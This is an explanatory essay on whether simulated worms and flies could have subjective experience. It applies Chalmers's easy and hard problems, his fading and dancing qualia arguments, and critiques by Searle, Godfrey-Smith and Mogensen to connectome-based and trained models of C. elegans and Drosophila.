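# Whether simulated worms and flies could have subjective experience: the easy and hard problems applied to simulated animals

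## What the easy and hard problems are, and what it means to simulate an animal

A simulated animal is a computer model that reproduces some features of a living one. Much of the research has focused on the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a microscopic worm with 302 neurons, and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, whose brain has about 140,000. *State of Brain Emulation*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), describes worm models that reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body and environment, and fly models that predict what particular circuits do in feeding and grooming. They deliberately left consciousness out of the survey.

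In September 2026, soon after the release of a new wiring map of the male fly's nervous system, people posted videos of a virtual fly playing the video game Beat Saber, and one Reddit user suggested that the fly was being tortured. Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Whether he is right depends partly on what "conscious" means. Discussions of that question usually start with the philosopher David Chalmers's 1995 distinction between the "easy" problems of consciousness and the "hard" one.

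### The easy problems

People use the word "consciousness" for several different things. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, began by listing those that science can already see how to explain:

- discriminating and categorising stimuli, and reacting to them
- integrating information
- reporting mental states
- having access to one's own internal states
- focusing attention
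- controlling behaviour deliberately
- being awake rather than asleep

The easy problems are to explain the items on this list. They are easy only in a relative sense, since Chalmers expected the details to take a century or two of difficult work. They are easy because each item amounts to the performance of a function, by which he means any causal role in producing behaviour. Finding the mechanism that performs a function is enough to explain it.

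Being awake just means being suitably receptive to one's surroundings and able to use what one picks up to direct one's behaviour. A physiologist who found the processes that make waking and sleeping animals behave differently would therefore have explained the difference. To explain integration, we need to find a mechanism that brings pieces of information together for later processes to use. To explain report, we need to find one that retrieves information about internal states and makes it available to speech. To explain internal access, we need to show how a system's own states affect what it does next. Discrimination, attention and control can be explained in the same way. Someone who accepted the full mechanism of verbal report but complained that nobody had explained reportability would have misunderstood the word, like someone who accepted that DNA stores and transmits hereditary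 information but still asked what made it a gene.

### The hard problem

Experience is the exception. Chalmers, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, says that an organism is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that organism. Seeing red, smelling mothballs and being in pain all have a felt quality. Even if scientists had explained every function connected with seeing red, down to the last neuron, a person could still ask why performing those functions comes with any experience at all, when it might have gone on "in the dark", and this time the question would involve no misunderstanding. The hard problem is to explain why any of the processing is accompanied by experience.

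Chalmers applied the point to a theory by Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who had proposed that oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex are the basis of consciousness, partly because such oscillations might bind together the colour and shape of a single object. Chalmers argued that, if they were right, their theory would explain binding, and perhaps some of memory, but not why bound information is felt. He thought the same would be true of any other mechanism, whether neural, computational or quantum. If he is right, adding detail to a simulation of an animal cannot explain why anything is felt, because the detail only helps explain more functions.

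Vitalists once held that no physical account could explain life, and biochemistry proved them wrong, which gives us a reason to doubt the similar claim about experience. Chalmers replies that the vitalists doubted whether physical processes could perform functions such as reproduction and adaptation, and gave up the doubt once it was clear that they could. With experience, he says, nobody disputes that physical processes perform the functions. His reply is good if experience is more than a set of functions, which some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, deny. Chalmers accepts that experience arises from physical processes and allows that it may play a role in cognition. He denies only that a description of the processes tells us why it arises.

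*Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers, 2003) discusses zombies, which are molecule-for-molecule identical to conscious beings but have no experience. Chalmers thinks zombies probably cannot exist under our laws of nature. But he argues that they are conceivable, that what is conceivable in the relevant way is possible in some universe, and that consciousness must therefore be something over and above the physical. Critics dispute every step of this argument.

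A simulated worm that felt nothing would not be a zombie in this sense, because a computer is physically nothing like a worm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* notes that many physicalists (people who hold that consciousness is wholly physical) accept that something that duplicates only a person's behaviour or functions might lack experience. So someone can deny that zombies are possible and still doubt that a simulated worm feels anything.

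### A worlked example: the worm that backs away

If an experimenter strokes the front of a *C. elegans* worm with a hair, the worm reverses, makes a deep turn and leaves in a new direction. If the touch is near the tail, it speeds up forwards. *The diverse functions of the DEG/ENaC family* describes this touch test as a standard laboratory test. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, worked out most of the wiring behind the response. They traced the connections between cells through serial electron-microscope sections, then killed the precursors of chosen cells with a laser and observed how the resulting worms behaved. The pathways contained six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (neurons between the sensory and motor ones) and 69 motor neurons.

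In rough outline, a touch at the front puts pressure on ion channels in three receptor neurons, the ALM pair and the single AVM, which produces an electrical signal. According to Schafer (2014), in *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, the ALMs connect directly to AVM through electrical connections, and AVM connects the same way to a pair of interneurons called AVD, which the reversal specifically requires. AVD belongs to a small group of command interneurons. AVD, AVA and AVE promote backward movement, while AVB and PVC promote forward movement.

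The command neurons act on the A-class motor neurons. *Excitatory motor neurons are local oscillators for backward locomotion* showed that A-class neurons can produce the backward rhythm without the interneurons above them, and that AVA suppresses or strengthens their activity depending on the animal's state. A motor neuron then releases acetylcholine, which contracts the muscle on one side of the body. The acetylcholine also activates another motor neuron, which releases the inhibitory transmitter GABA and relaxes the opposite muscle, as *Molecular Architecture of Genetically-Tractable GABA Synapses in C. elegans* explains. The body bends, and a series of these bends carries the worm backwards.

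Experimenters can also activate the circuit without touching the animal. *Microbial Light-Activatable Proton Pumps as Neuronal Inhibitors to Functionally Dissect Neuronal Networks* describes worms engineered so that light switches on their touch neurons. The worms reversed when light fell on the part of the body containing AVM and the ALMs, and the response was weaker when light of another colour silenced the command neurons at the same time. This is strong evidence that these cells cause the reversal and aren't just active during it.

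This solves much of the first easy problem on Chalmers's list for this one stimulus. We know how the worm tells a touch at the front from one at the back, and how each produces a different reaction. We can also begin to explain how the worm integrates some sensory information. Schafer describes a neighbouring circuit for nose touch that makes the worm reverse when several classes of sensor are active at once, as in a head-on collision, but may only make it pull its head aside when a few are. The touch circuit does not explain other easy problems, such as sleep and attention, and verbal report does not arise in an animal without language. Even within touch, Schafer notes that the roles of most signalling peptides in the receptor neurons are unknown.

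Even with all the missing detail added, there would still be a question whether the touch feels like anything to the worm. Schafer writes that nematodes perceive body touch mainly as "aversive". The evidence for this is that the worm moves away, though the word can also suggest discomfort. The chain from AVM to the muscles neither requires a feeling nor rules one out.

Each of us knows from our own case that experience occurs, and the hard problem is to explain why. We don't have that knowledge about a worm, so we have to ask whether it has any experience before we can ask why it does, and the worm cannot tell us.

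In *What It's Like To Be A Worm* (2026), Weir defines sentience as consciousness plus valence, the quality of feeling good or bad. Nausea has valence, whereas the sight of a brick wall may feel neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, whom Weir cites, have speculated that some ancient animals, such as jellyfish, had a meaningless "white-noise sensation" as a by-product of their nervous systems. Such an animal would have experience without sentience. So the touched worm might feel nothing, feel the touch without minding it, or find it unpleasant, and it could reverse in the same way in each case.

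### Three kinds of simulation

The phrase "simulated worm" can refer to very different things, and the differences lie mostly in what the model takes from the animal.

One extreme is a model trained to copy an animal's movements. A programmer builds a virtual body, gives it a controller, and adjusts the controller until the body moves like the real animal. No part of the controller has to correspond to a neuron. A worm simulated this way reverses when touched because training has linked that input to that output.

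A second kind of simulation is built from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make this map, researchers stain a nervous system with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace each cell from one slice to the next. *A C. elegans neuron both promotes and suppresses motor behavior* reports that the *C. elegans* connectome has 302 neurons, about 7,000 chemical synapses and 900 electrical junctions. Mineault explains how to write such a map as a table of numbers, where A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. A plus or minus sign can show whether the connection excites or inhibits.

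A table of connections does not do anything until someone adds a rule for how each neuron behaves. The commonest choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It works a little like a bucket with a small hole in it: input raises the level, the leak lowers it, and when the level reaches a mark the bucket tips over and starts again. In symbols,

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

where V is the neuron's voltage, V_rest the voltage to which it drifts back when left alone, I the incoming current, R the cell's electrical resistance and τ a constant that sets how slowly the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike, resets V and sends a pulse to every neuron downstream. The connectome sets the size of the pulse. If neuron i receives twenty synapses from one cell and two from another, a spike in the first cell pushes it ten times as hard, provided that all synapses count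 as equally strong.

That proviso involves a lot of guesswork. The map gives the number of synapses but, as Mineault points out, not how much current each one passes, how long the signal takes or the receiving cell's electrical properties. Modellers take these values from the literature, fit them to data or assume them; one well-known fly model gave every neuron identical settings. If a virtual worm of this kind reverses, it does so because activity starting in ALM and AVM spreads along the mapped connections to AVD and onwards. A model can fall short of that and still look impressive. In *Neural Interactome*, a simulation of the worm's nervous system, the researchers produced activity patterns associated with forward crawling by stimulating the tail-touch neurons, but they also fed current directly into the command neuron AVB.

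The third kind models the biophysics of the cells. The programmer replaces the bucket with equations for the ion channels in the membrane, and may divide each neuron into compartments to represent its shape. The simulation then calculates the voltage in AVD from the currents through particular channels. This requires far more data. According to Mineault, one would have to know, among other things, how each neuron branches and the concentrations of dozens of types of channel.

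It is not always obvious which kind a given simulation is. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that it was overtrained on a single music track and did not generalise to others, and Mineault adds that it made little use of what it saw. Some other demonstrations put a flexible trained controller on top of a real connectome, so the training produces the behaviour and the wiring is, in Mineault's words, "beside the point". These are good reasons to deny that anyone has copied a fly, but they would not apply to a model without these faults, and whether that model had subjective experience would still be an open question.

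Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" only for models that match a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing what goes on inside. They use "emulation" for models that implement the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail, and so behave like the original for the same reasons. In ordinary use, "simulation" covers both. A model run from a connectome is an attempt to move towards emulation, and a biophysical model goes further, but nobody yet knows which details a faithful copy needs. In the touch circuit, for example, Schafer reports that dopamine released by other sensory neurons keeps the ALM touch neurons sensitive to gentle touch, and that it reaches them outside the synapses. A model built only from the wiring would leave that influence out.

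### The animal, the copy and moral status

Disputes about simulated animals often shift between three questions: whether the real worm or fly has experience, whether a copy of its workings would have it, and whether the animal or the copy matters morally. The evidence for each is different.

Whether the real animal has experience is a question about biology and about what counts as a sign of experience in a creature that cannot speak. If the animal has none, a faithful copy is a poor candidate for experience, since it reproduces the workings of something that felt nothing. If the animal does have experience, a faithful copy would have it too, provided that experience depends on functional organisation, meaning the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers holds this view. If experience depends instead on the substrate,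 the physical material in which the organisation is realised, a perfect functional copy in silicon might have none. The kind of simulation also matters, because a model trained only to copy an animal's movements may not share its inner organisation.

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake and so can be wronged. Many people would connect moral status with sentience more readily than with experience alone, because a creature that finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant cannot suffer. On that view, the Reddit user's complaint holds only if the simulated fly can have unpleasant experiences.

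## The view that the right organisation is enough for experience

Chalmers argues that an account of what a brain does cannot explain why it has experience. He also thinks that anything organised like a conscious brain, in enough detail, would have the same experiences, whatever it was made of. These claims can look inconsistent, because if a brain's functions don't explain experience, it is unclear why copying them would produce it.

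Chalmers can consistently hold that physical accounts do not explain experience and that the right organisation is enough for it, because the first claim is about what we can explain and the second is about what occurs together in nature. He wants to treat experience as physicists treated electric charge. Nineteenth-century physicists could not derive electromagnetism from mechanics, so Maxwell and others treated charge and electromagnetic forces as basic and worked out the laws that govern them. In the same way, further laws of nature would connect physical processes with experience, and someone who knew those laws could work out which systems have it. Nobody could derive these laws from physics, and they would not explain why there is any experience at all, just as physics does not explain why there is any matter.

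In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers defends the principle of organisational invariance, which says that if a system has experiences, any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has experiences of exactly the same quality. We specify a functional organisation by listing its components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which the next states and the outputs depend on the present states and the inputs. The description has to be fine enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin doesn't share the experiences of a twin who is awake.

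Chalmers offers the principle as a law of nature, not a logical truth. He thinks that an unfeeling silicon duplicate of a person, like a zombie, is conceivable but could not exist under the laws of our universe. He calls this view nonreductive functionalism, which is compatible with both dualism and some forms of physicalism.

The principle tells us only that a system and its duplicates either all have experience or all lack it, not which organisations come with experience. We can therefore infer in both directions. If a living worm feels nothing, then a silicon worm with the same organisation feels nothing either, because if the silicon worm had experience, the living worm would too.

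Many people find the principle hard to believe. Ned Block imagined organising the population of China to do what a brain's parts do, and thought it bizarre to suppose that this would produce a group mind. John Searle raised the same objection about a system of water pipes. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, yet they do. But he admits that comparing intuitions does not settle the question, so he offers two thought experiments to resolve the disagreement.

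### Fading qualia

Chalmers assumes, for the sake of argument, that he is wrong and the right organisation is not enough for experience. He imagines a system called Robot that has exactly his functional organisation but, because it is made of silicon chips, has no qualia, the felt qualities of experience.

In the thought experiment, a surgeon turns Chalmers into Robot by replacing his neurons, one at a time, with chips that do the same local jobs. Tiny transducers convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach a chip into digital form, and convert its results back again. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, their chips can exchange digital signals directly. This continues until no neurons are left. The functional organisation stays the same throughout, so the behaviour does too.

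At the start of the thought experiment, Chalmers is watching a basketball game. He sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a shouting crowd and perhaps has a throbbing headache. Robot, at the end, experiences none of this, so the experience must disappear along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

If experience disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron eliminates a whole field of experience, and we could turn that experience on and off by switching between the neuron and its chip. Chalmers thinks this would require a kind of jump found nowhere else in the laws of nature. Where the jump happened would also be arbitrary, and this would look even odder if we replaced a few molecules at a time instead of whole neurons.

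If experience disappears gradually, there must be someone between Chalmers and Robot, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe sees a faded pink where Chalmers saw bright red, hears a distant rumble and feels only a slight twinge in his head. But Joe has the same functional organisation as Chalmers, so he exclaims about the bright red uniforms and may complain about the noise. If judging is a functional matter, he also judges that his experiences are vivid. Joe is therefore conscious, rational and paying attention, but wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because in the cases we know about, conscious people who can think about their experiences can generally judge them correctly. He concludes that Joe's experience hasn't faded and that Robot is conscious.

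Searle imagined a different outcome, in which you realise in horror that you are going blind as chips replace your neurons, but hear your own voice say that you see a red object. You would then be right about your experience but unable to report it. Chalmers answers that nothing in the system could be having the horrified thought. The remaining neurons do what they did before and the chips do what the replaced neurons did, so the thought would have to occur independently of everything going on in the head.

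### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot has experiences, they might differ from Chalmers's. Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. The fading argument does not rule this out, because the people between Chalmers and Robot could see intermediate colours and still be right about how vivid and varied their experiences were.

Chalmers deals with this possibility by considering the points where the surgeon has replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. Red and blue are so different that nobody could get from one to the other in ten unnoticeable steps. So at least two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, though they differ in no more than a tenth of their parts. Suppose the one with more neurons sees red and the other sees blue. We build a copy of the silicon circuit that replaces neurons in the second system, install it beside the matching neural circuit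 in the first, and add a switch that puts one or the other in control.

When we flip the switch, the person's experience should change from red to blue, because he is now physically almost the same as the second system. If we flip it repeatedly, his experience should alternate between the two. But he notices nothing and behaves no differently, because his functional organisation is the same as if we had left the switch alone. Chalmers thinks it absurd that someone could pay full attention to such a change and miss it. If that were possible, he argues, our own experiences might be changing all the time without our noticing, because the molecules in our brains change constantly while their functions stay the same.

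One loophole that Chalmers discusses matters for simulations. We cannot splice a circuit into a brain if it runs much faster or slower than the rest of the brain, and a computer might need an hour to simulate one second of a worm's life. Chalmers replies that we could test a version of the system that runs at the brain's speed. This leaves only the possibility that speed alone changes experience, which he considers arbitrary. He also concedes that the argument does not exclude very slight differences in experience, such as one between two neighbouring shades of red.

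Chalmers originally thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument. According to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, he now prefers the fading qualia argument.

### Replacing a worm's 302 neurons

We can try the same operation on *C. elegans*, starting with AVM, one of the front touch neurons. Its replacement chip needs a pressure sensor in place of the cell's ion channels and a way to pass current to the AVD interneurons. The worm still backs away from a touch. Next we replace the AVD neurons with chips, which can receive a digital signal from the AVM chip. The chips for the motor neurons still have to release acetylcholine onto living muscle, and the chips for the ALM touch neurons have to respond to dopamine that reaches them from outside their synapses. If any other cells, such as glia, contribute to the processing, Chalmers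 would count them as components and replace them too. At the end, 302 chips drive an otherwise living worm.

If the original worm found the touch unpleasant and the silicon worm feels nothing, then, as before, the feeling must have disappeared suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss is still odd, though perhaps less so than in a person, because one neuron is a third of one per cent of the worm's nervous system.

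A gradual loss of experience is much easier to accept in the worm than in Joe. After 150 replacements, the touch might be only half as unpleasant, and the worm would back away just as briskly. Joe's case was hard to accept because he was wrong about his own experience, but the worm has no beliefs about its experience. Chalmers himself limits his premise to conscious beings with "the appropriate conceptual sophistication". The dancing argument has the same weakness. If a switch made the touch unpleasant, then neutral, then unpleasant again, we would expect a person to notice, but we have no reason to expect a worm to.

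Chalmers doesn't think creatures must make judgements about their experience in order to have it, and denying experience to those that don't make them wouldn't help. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, he argues that a dog might have visual experiences without being able to think about them. He also finds it hard to see why the intuitions that lead us to attribute experience to dogs and cats should not extend to mice and flies. But his replacement arguments don't directly apply to animals that feel without reflecting, so they leave out more cases if there are more such animals.

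A weaker link between experience and behaviour might repair the argument. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers proposes a principle of structural coherence, on which the structure of experience matches the structure of the information available for controlling behaviour. A more intense emotion, for example, has a greater effect on later processing. If this is true of worms, a touch that felt half as bad should have less effect on what the worm does next, but in the half-silicon worm the effect is just as large as before. However, the evidence for the principle comes mainly from people, who know what they are experiencing and can report it.

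The better argument for the silicon worm is indirect. If the replacement arguments succeed for people, they support a general law that organisation fixes experience, whatever the material. It would be strange if silicon could do everything neurons do for experience in a human but not in a worm. Chalmers makes a similar point about systems whose parts we could not replace gradually for technical reasons. He argues that it would be arbitrary to limit the principle to systems on which we could run the test.

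This is a reasonable way to extend a law, but it means that the case for the silicon worm is no stronger than the case for Robot. A person going into the operation also knows that he is conscious, whereas with a worm we can conclude only that the silicon copy feels whatever the original felt, if it felt anything.

### What a program has to do

The silicon worm has a separate chip for each neuron, but most simulated worms are programs on ordinary computers. Someone might object that a program only describes a worm's organisation, as a textbook does. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, tries to define the difference between running a program and describing a system. In his account, a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure.

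In the simplest case, the computation is a table of rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′): in state S with input I, go to state S′ and give output O′. A physical system P implements the table if there is a mapping f, from P's physical states, inputs and outputs to the formal ones, such that for every rule:

if P is in state s with input i, where f(s) = S and f(i) = I, this reliably causes P to enter a state s′ and give an output o′, where f(s′) = S′ and f(o′) = O′.

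A single label S is too crude for a nervous system, which has many interacting parts. Chalmers therefore replaces it with a list, [S¹, S², S³, ...], in which each entry corresponds to a separate part of the physical system and has its own rule for how it depends on the others. For the worm, the list might have 302 entries, one for each neuron. If each neuron had only ten possible states, there would be 10³⁰² combinations, and the system would have to be disposed to make the correct transition from each.

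Most of those combinations never occur, but they still matter. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every computation of this simple kind, because we can label the successive states of a rock between 12:00 and 12:10 so that they follow the table. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replies that the labels fit only the states that happened to occur. To implement the table, the rock would also have to move to the right successor if it were in a different state.

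Suppose we recorded a worm's neural activity for ten minutes and played it back on 302 lamps, each flashing when its neuron was active. The lamps would reproduce the pattern of activity, but the lamp for AVM would have no effect on the lamp for AVD. If we turned off the AVM lamp, the others would flash as before. So the lamps do not have the worm's organisation, and neither does a connectome stored in a file. But when a program simulating the worm runs, the voltage stored for AVM affects the voltage the machine next stores for AVD, and a different AVM voltage would have affected it differently.

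Searle and others object that a computer model of a hurricane isn't a hurricane, so a model of a mind need not be a mind. Chalmers replies that a model can lack some properties of the original and still have others. Being a hurricane requires wind, and digestion requires particular chemistry, so a simulated worm doesn't digest anything, however good the program is. But some properties depend only on the pattern of causes among a system's parts, and a model with the same pattern has those properties too. Experience is one of them if the dancing qualia argument is sound.

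Also unlike the silicon worm, an ordinary processor may update the 302 neurons one after another. Chalmers imagines replacing neurons with little demons that do the same work, then letting demons take over their neighbours' jobs until one demon runs the whole system by keeping records on paper. He thinks the causal organisation survives among the marks on the paper, and that the experiences belong to the whole system rather than the demon. On this view, it doesn't matter that the processor, like the demon, does one thing at a time. Integrated information theory ties experience to the physical causal structure of the hardware, so it is incompatible with both this view and the principle of invariance.

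Running a program isn't enough for experience unless the program has the right organisation. A worm model with guessed synaptic strengths is a real causal system with 302 parts, but its parts may not affect one another as the worm's neurons do. In that case, the principle of invariance gives us no reason to think the model shares the worm's experiences.

Copying the worm's behaviour is not enough either. Block described a giant lookup table that lists a response to every possible history of inputs. If a worm could receive ten different inputs at each step, a table covering a hundred steps would need 10¹⁰⁰ rows for the full-length histories alone. A machine that used the table could match the worm's every movement, but nothing in it would correspond to AVM acting on AVD. Chalmers accepts that such a machine might have no mind. A controller trained to copy an animal's movements has many interacting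 parts, unlike a lookup table, but the fact that it reverses when touched does not show that those parts have the worm's organisation.

### Thermostats

A trained controller might still have experiences of its own, different from the worm's. Whether it does depends on which kinds of organisation are enough for experience, and Chalmers only speculates about this. He suggests that information has a physical aspect and an experiential one. If this is true of all information, simple information processing comes with simple experience. A mouse would have simpler experiences than a human, and a thermostat might have the simplest experiences of all.

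Chalmers reaches the same idea by a different route in his commentary on Lloyd. The philosopher Dan Lloyd had used a small artificial neural network as a model of consciousness, and Chalmers asked why an even simpler system, such as a thermostat, would not also serve. A thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output, and it distinguishes hot from cold. Chalmers has trouble finding a requirement that would exclude it. We do not require verbal report, since we attribute experience to dogs and cats. Complexity matters only if it makes some further function possible, and then we would need to know which function. In human colour vision, the essential features seem to be that the process makes certain discriminations and that the results are available for controlling behaviour, and very simple systems can do both.

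In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers asks where consciousness should "wink out" on a scale running from fish to slugs to neural networks to thermostats. According to *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, he said in the book that a thermostat would not think or be intelligent, but that it could reasonably turn out to have experience.

One can accept organisational invariance and reject Chalmers's speculation about information. He is much less confident of the speculation himself, and describes it as more of an idea than a theory. If it were right, almost any simulated worm would have some experience, including one that only copied a worm's movements, but so would a thermostat. That would not mean that either could suffer. The hard problem would also remain, because we understand completely how a thermostat works and would still have no idea why it felt anything.

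### Whether a chip can do exactly what a neuron does

Both replacement arguments assume that a chip can take over a neuron's function without changing it. Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that a perfect functional duplicate does not really make sense, because functional similarity is a matter of degree. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two processes that used to happen together might happen at slightly different times. There is no good answer to how exact the timing must be in a perfect copy. He expects such differences to build up as the replacement goes on, slightly changing the person's behaviour as well as their internal processes. In that case the organisation changes, and we have no reason to assume that the experience stays the same.

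Chalmers responded with a passage from *The Conscious Mind*. Neurons are noisy, so the same operation can turn out slightly differently each time. If a chip's output falls within the neuron's normal range of variation, the chip is as reliable as the neuron. Chalmers makes the same point about digital simulations of continuous processes. A simulation may not do exactly what the brain did on a given occasion, but it does something the brain might have done if the noise had been a little different.

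Godfrey-Smith objects that the noise is itself part of how living systems work. Neurons also change through their own activity and do not respond to the same stimulus the same way twice, so a chip that passes the test for one operation may stop matching the neuron over time.

He seems to be right that no copy will be exact, but this may not make fading qualia plausible. If Joe's chips run a millisecond late, he may speak a millisecond late, but he still says that the uniforms are bright red. If his reports matched a faded experience, he would say something quite different, and the chips would be bad copies. The objection is stronger against the silicon worm, which makes no reports. To apply the principle to any real simulation, we would also have to assume that small differences in organisation make at most small differences to experience. Chalmers's arguments support this assumption better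 for people than for worms.

If silicon could not do a neuron's job even approximately, the principle of invariance could still be true. As Chalmers says, it applies only to systems that share an organisation, so it would not apply to silicon worms. Godfrey-Smith thinks that experience probably depends on a kind of large-scale electrical activity that nervous systems have and present-day computers lack.

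### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Block objects even if we grant that the chips are perfect. According to Godfrey-Smith, Block thinks it begs the question to infer from unchanged behaviour that experience has not changed, because the dispute is about whether one can change without the other.

Mogensen discusses a more specific version of the charge. Chalmers says that Joe's mind is working properly because it works just as it did before the operation. Block replies that if Joe's experience has faded, the processes by which he introspects are seriously malfunctioning. We can deny this only by assuming that functional organisation alone determines whether something is malfunctioning, and someone who thinks that the material matters has no reason to accept that assumption.

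Real people can also be badly wrong about their experience. Some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, a condition called Anton syndrome. Chalmers says that these patients are not fully rational, whereas Joe reasons perfectly well. Mogensen thinks Chalmers still has to explain why Joe's mistake is so much harder to believe in than one that actually happens.

Chalmers is partly protected from this objection because he never claimed to have a proof. He says that an opponent can still believe in fading qualia, but has to accept more than she might have expected. His evidence is that people can generally judge their own experiences correctly. But everyone we have observed has a brain made of neurons, so the evidence fits equally well with the view that experience and judgement match because of the neurons. Mogensen agrees that the assumptions about introspection need a firmer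 basis, though he finds Joe's case so bizarre that he would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

### Borderline cases

Mogensen himself denies that Joe has a faded experience. Suppose that an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain. As the chips go in, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that is replaced bit by bit with gold. At some point there is no fact about whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. In the same way, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience, such as one of faded pink. So nobody who is definitely conscious is mistaken about what he feels, and no single replacement definitely removes the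 experience.

This requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen replies that evolution from single cells to humans was gradual, and that a sharp line between conscious and unconscious life along the way would not be credible.

Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries, though we cannot know where they lie. On their view, one particular chip ends the experience. Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Replacing a brain might likewise weaken whatever carries the experience without dimming the colours experienced.

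The response has trouble with a case in which the surgeon replaces only the neurons for vision. It is natural to think that Joe would then hear the crowd but see nothing, while insisting that he could see, and the original problem would return. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole, so that hearing cannot continue by itself while the status of the whole is unclear. In an earlier version of the paper, *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Mogensen admits that he goes back and forth about whether to believe this, and claims to have weakened Chalmers's argument without refuting it. He adds that rejecting the assumption may not help Chalmers either, because if activity in one part of the visual system can be conscious by itself, people may have experiences that never reach the parts of the brain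 responsible for introspection.

Mogensen notes that his assumption about wholes and parts needs to hold only for minds we expect to be capable of introspection, and the worm's is probably not one of them. So someone who thinks experience requires living neurons can say that a worm with 150 chips is a borderline case, or that it feels the touch only faintly, without explaining how the worm could be wrong about its own experience.

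## The view that experience depends on living nervous tissue

Someone who thinks experience requires living neurons has to explain what neurons contribute that a program does not. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that brains have causal powers that produce mental states, and that no machine gets those powers just by running a program.

Searle's main example concerned understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to one another. He follows the instructions so well that his written answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program does nothing more than he does, so he concluded that it understands nothing either. He also thought that running a program isn't enough to produce pain or love.

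### Simulating a brain and duplicating it

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT raised an objection to Searle. Suppose a program simulates, synapse by synapse, the neuron firings in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering questions about a story. If the speaker understands the story, it seems arbitrary to deny that the machine does. The objection applies directly to simulated animals, because a worm model built from a connectome attempts something similar on a much smaller scale.

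In reply, Searle replaces the computer with water pipes and a man who looks up in the program which valves to open and close. Each connection in the plumbing corresponds to a synapse, and once the man has turned the right valves, the Chinese answer comes out of the pipes. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together do. He adds that the man could memorise the layout and work the valves in his imagination. He says the simulation reproduces the formal pattern of neuron firings but leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states.

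Chalmers attributes mental states in such cases to the whole system, so the man's ignorance would not trouble him. He would also point out that the pipes affect one another. Searle can agree, since he allows that a running program can cause its own next stage, but he thinks this is the wrong power for producing mental states. Each stage in a simulation of photosynthesis also causes the next, yet the simulation makes no sugar. Nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to make us wet, and Searle thinks that people who expect a simulated pain to hurt are confusing simulation with duplication.

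Searle allowed that things other than human brains could have the right powers. He regarded brains as machines, and said that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think. He also said that Martians might think with a different chemistry. He treated this as a question for experiment, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

He also said that we attribute minds to dogs and monkeys because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and can see that they are made of similar stuff to us. He thought we would attribute a mind to a lifelike robot too, until we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. By that standard, we have a reason to attribute a mind to a living fly cleaning its antennae that we don't have for a simulated fly making the same movements.

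### What a simulation does duplicate

Chalmers answered the hurricane comparison by arguing that a model can keep some of the original's properties. For example, a program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 gets 42, which is a real sum. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that computers can be conscious, accepts this point. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, an article for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, he says that simulating a process is enough to produce it when the process is itself a computation.

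Searle said that his desk adding machine could calculate but that its symbols meant nothing to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a stricter position, on which a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. But a shopkeeper who uses the adding machine gets the right total on either view, so the machine can add, whatever else it may lack.

Many of the abilities on Chalmers's list of easy problems seem to be ones a simulation can actually have, just as a computer simulating addition really adds, even though one simulating rain makes nothing wet. A simulated worm that responds differently to touches at its front and its tail does discriminate between them, in Chalmers's functional sense. To know whether a simulation could also have experience, we would have to know whether experience consists in, or at least always accompanies, some pattern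 of causes that a computer can have.

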